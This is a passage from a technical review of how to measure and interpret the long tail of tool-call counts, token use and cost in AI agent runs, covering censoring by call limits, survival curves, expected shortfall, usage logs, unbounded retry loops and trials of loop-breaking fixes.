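The usual remedy is to treat the task as the unit of analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this for average scores with clustered standard errors, which count a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation. For percentiles, a researcher can instead bootstrap over tasks by drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each drawn task, recomputing the percentile, and repeating this a few thousand times. Ye and colleagues resampled questions this way to get intervals for their reductions in tool calls. But a bootstrap can't include hard tasks that the sample missed,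 so its interval for P99 is too narrow when there are few tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and describes its intervals as approximate. *GYROval* cites a common threshold of about 50 groups.

The bootstrap is also the better method for comparing two agents. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) states that the intervals from ordered values don't extend to a difference between two percentiles. Resampling the same tasks for both agents gives an interval for that difference.

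None of this applies if the question is only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a nightly job that never changes. There are no unseen tasks to generalise to, so it is right to repeat the same tasks many times.

### What a call limit does to the figures

Nearly every harness has a call limit, and stuck agents are the ones that reach it. Ye and colleagues note that runs ending in a repetition loop often continue to the limit and never produce an answer. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to make Bing a browser's default search engine and failed at its limit of 100 steps, after wasting 72 of them in ten loops. How long it would have run without the limit is unknown, and could be 101 steps or 10,000.

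The table shows how a limit of 50 calls affects the 95/5 example. The last column includes only the runs that finished, which in this example are the successful ones.

| Measure | No limit | Limit of 50, all runs | Limit of 50, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| P95 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| P99 | 80 | 50 | 29 |
| Share of runs at the limit | none | 1.8% | none |

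The limit stops 1.8% of runs, which is more than 1%, so P99 equals the limit and should be reported as "more than 50". P95 is unaffected because the limit stops less than 5% of runs. In general, a limit does not change a percentile if the share of runs it stops is no larger than the share above that percentile. Every report should therefore include the share of runs stopped at the limit.

The mean of 3.5 tool calls is correct under this limit, but it underestimates how many calls the agent would make without the limit.

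Counting only successful runs makes the problem considerably worse. It removes the runs that got stuck, and with them the share of runs that hit the limit, which readers could have used to notice the problem. An agent with a P99 of 80 calls then appears to have a P99 of 29. This column is useful for showing how many calls a success normally takes, but it can't show how many calls the failures used.

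A researcher also can't always work out the effect of a lower limit from old runs. *EmailBench* counts how many of each model's successes finished by the fifth iteration, but says these figures don't predict results under a limit of five, because a different limit could change what the agent does.

### Survival curves for runs of unknown length

A survival curve estimates, for every $n$, the share of runs that would still be going after $n$ calls, which is the tail $P(N > n)$ from the previous section. Statisticians developed methods for estimating such curves in medicine, where a study often ends while some patients are still alive.

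*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains why the two obvious shortcuts fail. Treating a censored run as finished underestimates survival, and dropping it throws away the knowledge that it lasted at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both. If $r_k$ runs were still going just before call $k$ and $d_k$ of them finished at that call, then

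$$\hat S(n) = \prod_{k \le n}\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{r_k}\right).$$

Suppose six runs finished after 1, 2, 2, 4, 8 and 12 calls, and server outages stopped two others after 5 and 10. The estimated share still going after 8 calls is

$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{7}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Treating the two interrupted runs as finished would give a quarter, and dropping them would give a sixth.

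The estimator works only if the runs that were cut off resemble those that continued. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) states this as the assumption of independent censoring. A call limit fixed in advance satisfies it, but the assumption fails if an engineer or an automatic loop detector stops runs because they look stuck. A limit on tokens or money may also violate it, because it stops runs with long outputs after fewer calls, and those may be the ones that are stuck.

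When every run has the same limit, the curve is the raw share of unfinished runs, and it ends at the limit. No method can recover what happens afterwards unless the researcher assumes a shape for the tail, as *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* also points out. A practical solution is to let some runs continue. With 1,000 runs of the 95/5 example and a limit of 50, about 18 runs reach the limit. Letting nine of them, picked at random, run to completion would add around 450 calls to a total of about 3,500 and give at least a rough idea of the tail. Choosing the runs at random preserves independence.

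*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) develops a more careful version of this. The user runs each task up to some step, and a stopping rule then determines how much further to observe it, keeping the average number of extra steps per task within a budget. Because the researchers design the rule, they know its probabilities and can correct for them. The method gives an upper bound on the number of steps for each new task, meant to hold with a chosen probability.

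Drawing the curve with a logarithmic vertical axis helps because a constant escape probability then gives a straight line. In the 95/5 example, the line drops steeply for several calls and then becomes much flatter. This bend is easier to see in the plot than in any single percentile. As the previous section showed, either the agent or the tasks could cause it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these tools to agents that could end a 20-step episode early by making a claim. It treats agents that never made one as censored at step 20. It estimates survival curves, the chance of ending at each step (the same kind of quantity as the escape rate), and the restricted mean, which is the area under the survival curve up to the step limit. The mean of 3.5 calls in the table above is a restricted mean.

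### Giving up and being cut off

If an agent makes 12 calls and then tells the user it can't do the task, it has finished, and its count of exactly 12 is complete for estimating cost. If the harness stops an agent at 50 calls, the agent's count is "at least 50". A log that records both runs only as failures doesn't show which count is exact and which is a minimum.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats runs that reach a step budget as censored, because the benchmark fixed the budget in advance (for example, 7 steps for HotpotQA and 30 for WebShop). It doesn't treat a run as censored if it stopped because the harness couldn't parse the agent's output, since malformed output is itself evidence that the agent was struggling.

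The distinction matters most when a researcher wants to estimate how many calls an agent needs to succeed. Suppose that of 100 runs, 40 give up at call 3, 30 succeed at call 5, and 30 reach the limit. If the researcher treats the runs that gave up as censored, 60 runs remain at call 5 and half of them succeed, so the estimated chance of success is 50%, even though only 30% of all runs succeeded. The estimate is right only if the agents that gave up would have done as well as the others had they continued, which is unlikely. The researcher can correct this by treating giving up as a competing ending and multiplying the success rate at each call by the share of all runs still going, which gives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$.

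A low call count is a good sign only when read alongside the success rate, because an agent can lower its P99 by quitting at the first error.

### Expected shortfall

A percentile marks where the longest runs begin but doesn't measure how long they get. If the escape probability in the 95/5 example dropped from 0.02 to 0.002 once a run passed 80 calls, P99 would still be 80, but the runs beyond it would average 580 calls.

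Expected shortfall is the average of the runs beyond the percentile. With whole-number counts, the share of runs beyond P99 can be slightly less than 1%, and a definition that allows for this is

$$\mathrm{ES}_u = Q_u + \frac{E[\max(N - Q_u,\, 0)]}{1-u}.$$

In the original example, any run still going after 80 calls is stuck and needs another 50 on average, so the expected shortfall at the 99% level is about 130 calls. With the limit of 50 calls, the expected shortfall is 50, because the worst 1% of runs are all cut off at the limit. Like P99, it is then only a lower bound.

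Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, compared the two measures in a different setting. They had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a batch on a graphics processor, and scored each rule by its change in cost from a first-come, first-served rule on the same stream of requests. Selecting rules by the average change lowered costs by 29.8% on average, but in the worst 5% of cases costs rose by 9.2%. Selecting by either the 95th percentile or expected shortfall lowered costs by 12.3% on average. In the worst 5% of cases, costs still fell by 4.1% with the percentile and by 6.0% with expected shortfall. They reject selecting by the single worst case because one outlier can decide the outcome.

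Their use of differences is also useful for testing fixes to an agent. Some tasks need many calls however well the agent works, and taking the difference between the old and new versions' counts on the same task removes those calls from the result. But counts vary from run to run, so with one run of each version the largest differences may only reflect luck. Averaging several runs of each version per task before taking the difference would reduce this problem.

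Expected shortfall is noisier than the percentile. At the 99% level with 1,000 runs, it is the average of the ten longest, and its standard error in the example is roughly 22 calls, compared with 16 for P99. If the distribution has an infinite mean, as in the reinforcement model with $c = 1$, expected shortfall is also infinite, and the estimate keeps growing with the sample. For most studies of agents, it is sensible to report expected shortfall at the 95% level, which averages five times as many runs.

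### What studies report

Few studies of agents report any of this, but *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the mean, median and P95 of both model calls and tokens per run for customer-service tasks. The table shows the figures for its plain tool-calling agents, which query the model once per turn.

| Model and tasks | Mean calls | Median | P95 | Turn limit | Mean tokens | P95 tokens |
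|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 32,500 | 53,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 13.1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 32,100 | 44,000 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 58,300 | 129,000 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 18.4 | 17 | 30 | 30 | 52,900 | 107,000 |

Every P95 for calls equals the limit, as does one of the medians, so these figures reflect the harness more than the agents. They do show that at least about 5% of runs in each row, and about half in the second, used every turn. The token figures are more informative because runs with the same number of turns can use different numbers of tokens, but the limit lowers them too. The PruneTIR results in the previous section had the same problem, with a P95 at the limit of 50 calls.

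*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) shows the whole distribution of calls for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 330 tasks in the business software ServiceNow, with separate histograms for successes and failures. The failures have a peak near zero, from agents that failed almost at once, and a slight bump above 30 calls, which the paper attributes to agents stuck in unproductive loops. An average would hide both groups, so the histograms are more useful than the mean of 10.5 calls that the paper gives elsewhere.

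The histogram shows any run of more than 50 calls as 50. If four or more of the 330 runs are in that last bar, a reader can't recover P99. The tasks also come from only 33 types, with ten variants each, so the effective sample is smaller than 330. Bechard and colleagues account for this when they measure consistency by resampling whole task types.

*EmailBench* reports the mean number of tool calls separately for passing and failing runs, with one run per task. For OpenAI's o3, the means are 4.63 for passes and 7.06 for failures, as one would expect if failing agents flounder. For GPT-5, they are 3.02 and 1.52. This reversal comes largely from 71 failures in which the model made no calls. Leaving those out raises the mean for failures to about 2.7. One can't tell from a mean whether a few runs were much longer than the rest.

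Most work on repetition reports rates or averages. Otani and colleagues give the share of tasks with a repeated call, and Chen and colleagues report that looping runs used 11,000 more tokens on average. Yu and colleagues pool all steps and find that repeats made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks. The same percentage could result from every failed run repeating a moderate share of its steps or from a few runs repeating almost all of theirs.

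The newer research on agent reliability still doesn't measure the upper percentiles of tool-call counts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures whether an agent succeeds consistently over repeated runs, reworded requests and faulty tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studies how much behaviour varies over 19 tasks with simulated tools, and cites an earlier finding that agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences in ten runs. That count ignores the length of each sequence, so a run with 80 identical calls adds no more to it than a run with three. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors separately instead of combining them into one score, but its list of standard metrics has no upper percentile of calls or cost. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) mentions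 that repeated runs of one task occasionally take a very expensive path, but none of the many cost measures in its table of 16 representative papers is an upper percentile.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with resource consistency, one of twelve metrics they applied to 15 models. They run each task repeatedly and divide the standard deviation of resource use, such as the number of calls, by its mean. They average these ratios and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no variation.

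In the 95/5 example, an agent with no stuck runs would score 0.49. If runs get stuck by chance and each task has many runs, the score falls to 0.03. If instead 5% of the tasks are hard in every attempt, the score stays at 0.49, because every run of a hard task is long and resource use varies hardly more, relative to its mean, than on an easy task. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to resource use, where a percentile over all tasks would reflect both kinds of stuck run.

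## What cost records from benchmarks and real use show

A few runs are far larger than the rest, whether researchers measure them in tokens, dollars, calls or minutes. Stuck agents cause some of these runs. In one benchmark configuration, failed edits made up about half of all tool calls. But large tasks also produce long runs, and the published records of everyday use lack enough detail to tell how much of their long tail comes from repetition.

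### Variation between tasks and between runs

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Each model made four independent attempts at every issue, using the OpenHands framework. On average, the issue that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the issue that used the fewest.

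Runs on the same issue differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, but differences that large must be rare. For each model, the highest token count on an issue was, on average, about twice the lowest. This ratio can't be lower than 1, so if it averages 2, at most about 17 of a model's 500 issues can have a 30-fold difference.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Repeated views and edits of the same file were much more frequent in the more expensive runs. The researchers interpret this as inefficient searching, though they note that redundancy doesn't dominate every expensive run.

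These agents were not necessarily stuck. An agent has more chances to open the same file twice in a longer run, and if it views a file after editing it, it gets new content. On the 230 issues that all eight models solved, about half of the higher-cost models' file actions were repeats on the same file, so agents can repeat actions this way often and still succeed.

Token use also depends partly on how tidy the code is. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of code repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 33 tasks, ten times per task on each version. On the cleaner code, the agent returned to files it had already edited 34% less often and used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, with no change in its pass rate. They excluded the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from the median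 for their task, so the result may not hold for the longest runs.

### Why tokens can grow faster than calls

A long tail in tokens doesn't require an equally long tail in calls, because the harness sends the whole history with every query. If the first prompt has $b$ tokens and each call adds $a$ more, a run with $n$ queries reads

$$T = nb + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, a run of 100 queries reads 41 times as many tokens as a run of 10.

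When the second term dominates, $T$ is roughly $an^2/2$. A constant escape probability $q$ then gives

$$P(T > t) \approx (1-q)^{\sqrt{2t/a}},$$

which shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Token use can therefore have a heavy tail in the strict sense even when the number of calls does not. In practice, shortened histories limit this growth, and the discount for reused input makes the bill grow more slowly than the token count.

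### A tail made of failed edits

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of stuck agents producing a long tail. They ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking mode on and off. They counted turns. In each turn, the agent makes one or more tool calls and receives the results.

On ADE-Bench, a set of data analytics tasks, Gemma averaged 18.0 turns with thinking and 108.8 without it. The longest run without thinking took 786 turns. Across all tasks, Gemma without thinking made 2,757 edit calls, and 95.4% of them failed. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agent was trapped in a loop of trying to change files, receiving errors and trying again.

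Edits were 51.2% of this version's tool calls, so failed edits were about 49% of all its calls. If each turn contained roughly one call, removing the failed edits would leave an average of about 56 turns, still three times the average with thinking. Some of the remaining calls were probably attempts to find out why the edits had failed. The researchers didn't compare the arguments of the failed edits, so the share of exact repeats is unknown.

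The same model had long runs elsewhere without so many errors. On GAIA, Gemma without thinking reached 617 turns. Its three least reliable tools failed only about 80 times over all the GAIA tasks, and every other tool failed in at most 1.7% of calls. Most of the calls in the 617-turn run must have returned no error. The agent may still have been stuck, for example in searches that worked but found nothing useful, which would not be visible in a count of failed calls.

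Other long runs look more like ordinary work. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, Qwen with thinking turned off averaged 62.4 turns per run. Its runs were consistently long, and only 7.9% of its shell commands failed.

### What failed runs cost

Failed runs usually use more resources than successful ones, but how much more depends on the unit of measurement. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, tested four agents with four models on 35 tasks. In each task, the agent had to install a program-analysis tool and run it on an open-source project, with a limit of $2 and five hours. Failed runs took 2.77 times as many cycles as successful ones but cost only 1.27 times as much.

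A cycle in a failed run therefore cost less than half as much as one in a successful run, although growing histories should make cycles in failed runs more expensive. This is probably because the averages combine different models, and the cheaper ones failed more often and could take more cycles before reaching the $2 spending limit. The limit also cut off the most expensive failures.

In one of the failures, an agent spent all 120 iterations trying to build an analysis tool, switching between build programs, Java versions and nonexistent version labels. It never discovered that a C++ compiler was missing. Because it kept changing its approach, a rule that counts exact repeats would probably miss most of these attempts. In another, an agent lost 17 of 25 iterations because several package installations were blocking each other. It completed the analysis, but an outdated status message led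 it to conclude that its environment had failed.

If a successful run costs $C_s$, a failed one costs $C_f$, and a share $p$ of runs succeed, the cost per solved task is

$$C_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,C_f.$$

The best existing agent in the study succeeded on 57% of tasks, averaged over the four models. With a failed run costing 1.27 times as much as a successful one, each solved task would cost 1.96 times as much as a successful run, counting failed runs. If failed and successful runs cost the same, the figure would still be 1.75. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from the number of failed runs rather than their higher price.

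Bai and colleagues also found that models differ in how many tokens they use on tasks they can't solve. They compared 100 issues that all eight models failed with the 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed issues, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. The researchers suggest that models can't reliably detect an unsolvable task and stop. Harder issues may also require more reading, but that alone wouldn't explain why Kimi-K2's increase was so much larger on the same issues.

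Failed runs can accumulate more or less context than successful ones, because some agents fail early and some successes take a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen with thinking accumulated an average of 79,200 tokens of context in failed runs and 44,400 in successful ones. But on SWE-bench Pro, Gemma without thinking accumulated 72,300 tokens in failed runs and 82,200 in successful ones.

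### Calls, cost and time in everyday use

Agents in benchmarks work on isolated tasks, while people at work ask them for anything from a quick explanation to a new feature. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and about 430,000 tool calls. A request runs from the user's message to the agent's final response.

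| Per request | Median | Mean | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
| Cost at list prices | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Response time | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

The distribution of calls is much more uneven than it would be if agents had a constant chance of stopping after each call. With the same mean, a constant chance would give a median of 7 calls and a P99 of 52. Stuck agents may not be the cause, since a mixture of small questions and large programming jobs would have the same effect.

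Cost is somewhat less uneven than the number of calls. Its P99 is 28 times the median, compared with 56 times for calls. Most requests come in the middle of a session, when the history is already long. The median query reads about 119,000 tokens of history and adds 875 new ones, so each further query costs nearly the same as the last. In the formula above, $b$ is large enough that the total grows almost in proportion to $n$.

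In a larger version of the data, described on the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, calls that lasted over a minute were 3.4% of all calls but took up 83.6% of tool time. These include slow shell commands and calls that wait for another agent to finish or for the user to answer a question, so a high share of tool time doesn't indicate that an agent is stuck.

Measuring tool time can also fail to reveal a severe loop. In the ADE-Bench runs, an edit call took 0.07 seconds on average, so all 2,757 edit calls took a little over three minutes in total. Nearly all the time and money in such a loop goes into querying the model again after each error.

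Anthropic has much more data on Claude Code, but measures only the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic attributes the rise to users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It argues that if better models were the only cause, turn length would have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly.

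That argument is reasonable but doesn't rule out stuck runs. If users give agents more ambitious tasks and watch them less closely, both useful work and unnoticed loops could last longer. Anthropic's data on interruptions suggest that unproductive turns are common enough to matter. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 17% to Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive". New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If both groups interrupt for similar reasons, users stop roughly 1% of turns for being slow, hanging or excessive, ten times the 0.1% that lie beyond the 99.9th percentile.

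A slow server or an overly large change could also lead a user to interrupt, so not all of these turns were loops. Interruptions also make the tail look shorter, as a call limit does.

Spending records from a whole company have the same problem. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared the weekly token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with the code changes they committed. They estimate that at most about two fifths of token use was unrelated to the week's commits, and this share includes useful research and planning as well as waste. Weeks with above-median token use and no commits accounted for only 3% of tokens. A token count can't show which tokens went into failed attempts.

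### Separating repetition from useful work

To find out how much of the tail is repetition, researchers would need to record four things for each run:

- the tool and arguments of every call;
- the result, and whether it was an error;
- how the run ended, and whether the agent completed the task;
- the time spent on the model, on tools and on waiting for a person.

They could then add up the looping actions in the longest runs. If run $i$ has $N_i$ calls, of which $L_i$ are looping actions, the share of repetition beyond P99 is

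$$S = \frac{\sum_{i:\,N_i > Q} L_i}{\sum_{i:\,N_i > Q} N_i},$$

where $Q$ is the P99. A value near 1 would mean that the tail is mostly repetition. A value near 0 would mean that it consists of long work or of failed attempts that differ each time, and the outcomes of the runs would help to tell these apart. The nearest existing figure comes from Chen and colleagues, whose results for Qwen3-8B put looping actions at about 60% of the extra length of looping runs, though this covers all such runs and not just the longest.

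Waiting calls would need separate treatment. About 22% of Codex's calls in TraceLab use a tool called `write_stdin`, often to wait for an earlier command to finish. An agent that checks on a slow build five times may make the same call and get the same empty result each time. Chen and colleagues' rule counts this as looping, even though the agent is right to wait.

Privacy is the main obstacle to publishing such records. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of all tool inputs and outputs from their public data and kept only the character counts. Researchers could instead replace each input and output with a keyed hash, a code that is the same for identical texts but doesn't reveal them. Anyone could then count exact repeats, though not reworded ones.

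The existing data could give an upper limit on consecutive exact repeats of failed calls. SyFI TraceLab counts calls that returned errors, and identical calls have inputs of equal length. Counting consecutive failed calls to the same tool with the same input length would therefore include every such repeat, along with some different calls whose inputs happen to be equally long.

### Agents without an effective limit

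The harness determines whether a stuck run can become very long. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in agent programs that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on 6,549 Python projects built with eight common agent frameworks. Their analyser reported 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects.

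The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. For example, the planner in a project called LiteRAG prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and prompts the model again. This has the same weakness as deleting a failed call from the history, because the model doesn't receive any information about what went wrong.

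Another case is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and queries the model again, repeating this until the answer is not empty. Each retry lengthens the prompt and so costs more.

An agent limited to ten turns can still take an unlimited number in total if another part of the program restarts it whenever its answer fails a check. Hou and colleagues therefore tested whether a limit covered the whole cycle, including restarts.

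The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents get stuck. The analyser accepts a framework's default limit as effective, and it can't detect an agent that makes no progress within its limit, such as one that wastes all 50 of its allowed calls. An unlimited cycle in the code, on the other hand, may never cause a problem if the model always gives a usable answer.

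*Loop Engineering* (2026) reports that, of 256 code repositories inspected for agent loops, 101 contained a spending or turn limit and only 10 contained a cost record. Some developers may set limits or keep records outside the repository, so the actual numbers could be higher.

### What a loop can do in deployment

Hou and colleagues cite blog posts and community reports of unbounded loops in deployed systems. These reports show that the problem occurs outside benchmarks, but not how often. Overspending isn't good evidence of loops either. Agarwal and colleagues mention that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, but that could have happened simply because engineers used the tools more than expected.

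The static analysis found that 65 of the 68 unbounded cycles could run up model costs, making higher spending the most common risk. Five could exhaust an outside service's rate limit, the number of requests it accepts in a given time. If several agents share that limit, one stuck agent can cause errors for the others, and their retries add to the load.

A stuck agent can also slow down other agents on the same server by taking up memory. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing a server from 15 to 20, the server ran out of memory for storing their histories. The share of prompt tokens it could reuse dropped from 98.9% to 16.8%, and each request's output slowed from 30 to 17 tokens per second. The study didn't test stuck agents, but an agent in a loop takes up memory just as a productive one does.

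Repeated calls do the most damage when each one changes something outside the agent, as with the database record stored twice after a timeout. Overwriting a file with the same exchange rate a second time changes nothing further, but sending a payment twice moves the money twice. If each payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a detector that waits for three identical calls in a row acts only after the third payment.

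Many payment services handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and doesn't pay again. This works only if the harness reuses the key when the agent repeats a call, because the service treats a request with a new key as a new payment.

Irreversible actions seem uncommon so far. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls made through its public API, and 0.8% of them (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure leaves out duplicates that someone can undo but has to find first.

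How much a loop costs depends largely on how soon someone notices. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but experienced users auto-approve every action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. In TraceLab, one in ten gaps before a user's next message lasted more than 20 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than 13.9 hours. These gaps roughly indicate how long a person may be away from the agent.

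The median query in TraceLab took about five seconds, including its tool calls, and cost 7 cents. At that rate, a stuck agent would make about 240 calls and spend $17 in 20 minutes, or about 10,000 calls and $700 in 13.9 hours. A limit of 100 calls per request would stop the agent after about eight minutes and $7, but that limit would also have cut off more than 1% of the requests in TraceLab, some of which were probably useful work.

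## Trials of run-time fixes and of training

A call limit caps the calls wasted in a stuck run but leaves the task unfinished. Researchers have therefore tried to get the agent out of the loop while it can still finish. Breaking the loop should raise the success rate if the loop was the only obstacle, but an agent that looped because it didn't know what to do will probably fail anyway, perhaps with fewer calls.

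In most of the trials, suppressing repetition alone did little to raise success rates. They rose more clearly when the fix also supplied a better next step, and in some of the stronger models after training.

### Warnings and resampling

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) trained an open coding model with 32 billion parameters and ran it on SWE-bench Verified. More than 25% of its runs contained a sequence of at least ten identical basic commands, compared with less than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A run with a sequence of ten had an 89% chance of failing.

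The detector ignores a command's arguments, so it counts opening four different files in a row as repeating the same action four times. File views made up 73% of the longest sequences. Some of these views were surely useful, so the detector is prone to false alarms.

After four file views in a row, or six uses of any other command, the harness added a warning to the output and suggested a search command instead. If the sequence reached six views or eight uses of another command, the harness resampled the model's next action up to ten times, until it got a different command. For longer sequences, it also raised the sampling temperature or inserted text into the model's own turn.

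Long sequences became much rarer, but the agent solved 38.4% of the issues, compared with 40.2% in the main result. The difference is nine issues and could easily be chance, but a large benefit is harder to reconcile with the result. If a quarter of runs had a long sequence and 89% of those runs failed, the other runs failed about half the time. If the repetitive runs had failed only that often, success would have risen by about 10 percentage points. Variations of the method gave similar results. The researchers suggest that repetition may be a symptom of the model's difficulty with an issue.

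### Blocking duplicates and stopping runs

Chen and colleagues tested several controls on Qwen3-8B without training it, using 300 CodeGym tasks and summarised histories. Their duplicate blocker does not run a repeated call, but returns the earlier result with a warning. Three other controls act when a separate detector finds that the agent is stuck. One makes the model criticise its own work, another gives it a reminder, and the third ends the run. The controls in the last two rows of the table change only the decoding.

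The final column shows the number of tokens used in all runs divided by the number of solved tasks. Chen and colleagues count each piece of text once, although the model processes it again at every step, so these figures are lower than the number of tokens a provider would bill for.

| Control | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
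| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 | 95,000 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 | 98,000 |
| Self-criticism | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 | 99,000 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 | 98,000 |
| Ending the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 | 100,000 |
| Temperature of 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 | 18,500 | 63,000 |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 | 14,700 | 51,000 |

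The blocker's 46.7% includes calls it refused. Counting only the calls that ran, 5.7% of runs contained a loop, so the blocker kept nearly all loops from reaching the environment. But the agent was just as stuck, since it proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It also still had to write out each refused call in full.

A blocker can also refuse a useful call. About 30% of the untreated agent's repeated calls returned something new. In the server-counting task, for example, the agent should repeat its search after marking a server as visited, because the search then finds the next one. A blocker that refused every repeat would return the old server instead.

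Ending stuck runs saved 10% of the tokens per task but lost so many successes that each solved task became slightly more expensive.

The two decoding changes had both the highest success rates and the highest loop rates. Each result comes from a single run through the tasks, so a gain of 4 points may be partly luck. Still, the table doesn't support using the loop rate as a stand-in for success.

### Notices to the agent

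Yang and colleagues, whose pilot study led them to wait for three identical calls, later built ToolPulse, a program that watches a coding agent's calls and adds a message when it detects one of several patterns. They tested it on 90 bug-fixing tasks in Python, C++ and Java with three models. Each model attempted each task once without ToolPulse and once with each of four kinds of message.

Some of ToolPulse's detectors catch more than exact repeats. One labels each call, for example as "edit" or "test run with failure", and detects any sequence of labels that occurs three times in a row. Another compares three neighbouring stretches of the run by features such as the tool, its arguments and the length of the output, and triggers if all three are similar. A third detects when the same error occurs twice with no change to the program or environment in between.

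A language model, Kimi-K3, judged whether these triggers were justified and whether the behaviour stopped. Fixed rules determined the result for identical calls and edits to unread files. Kimi-K3 judged some cases unclear, so the numbers don't always add up to the total.

| Pattern | Triggers | False alarms | Behaviour stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 | not judged | 80 of 164 |
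| Same sequence of labels three times | 48 | 19 | 19 of 29 |
| Three similar stretches | 1,841 | 700 | 715 of 1,134 |
| Same error without a change in between | 154 | 42 | 100 of 110 |
| Edit to a file the agent hasn't read | 86 | not judged | 67 of 86 |

The broad similarity detector produced by far the most triggers, and 38% of them were false alarms. With the simpler exact-repeat detector, repetition stopped after 80 of the 164 triggers, but in 60 of those cases the agent began repeating a call again later in the task. Only 20 triggers, or 12%, led to a lasting stop.

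Even these figures may overstate the effect of the messages, because the agent might have stopped without them, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in the pilot study. To measure that effect, researchers would have to withhold the message at random after some triggers and compare what the agent does next with and without it.

More elaborate messages weren't better overall. A plain reminder led to a substantive correction after 68% of the justified triggers, compared with 59% for a reminder with fixed advice and 56% for advice written by a second model. With the second model's advice, the similarity detector often triggered at every step, in one case 30 times in a row. A few runs with many triggers therefore count heavily in these percentages.

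The agent fixed 101 of 270 bugs without messages and between 99 and 105 with them. Plain reminders had the best total. With them, the agent fixed 15 bugs it had not fixed without messages, but failed to fix 11 that it had. Running the same agent twice could easily produce a net difference of four. Token use fell in some settings, but most of the confidence intervals for the change include zero.

### Handing over to a stronger model

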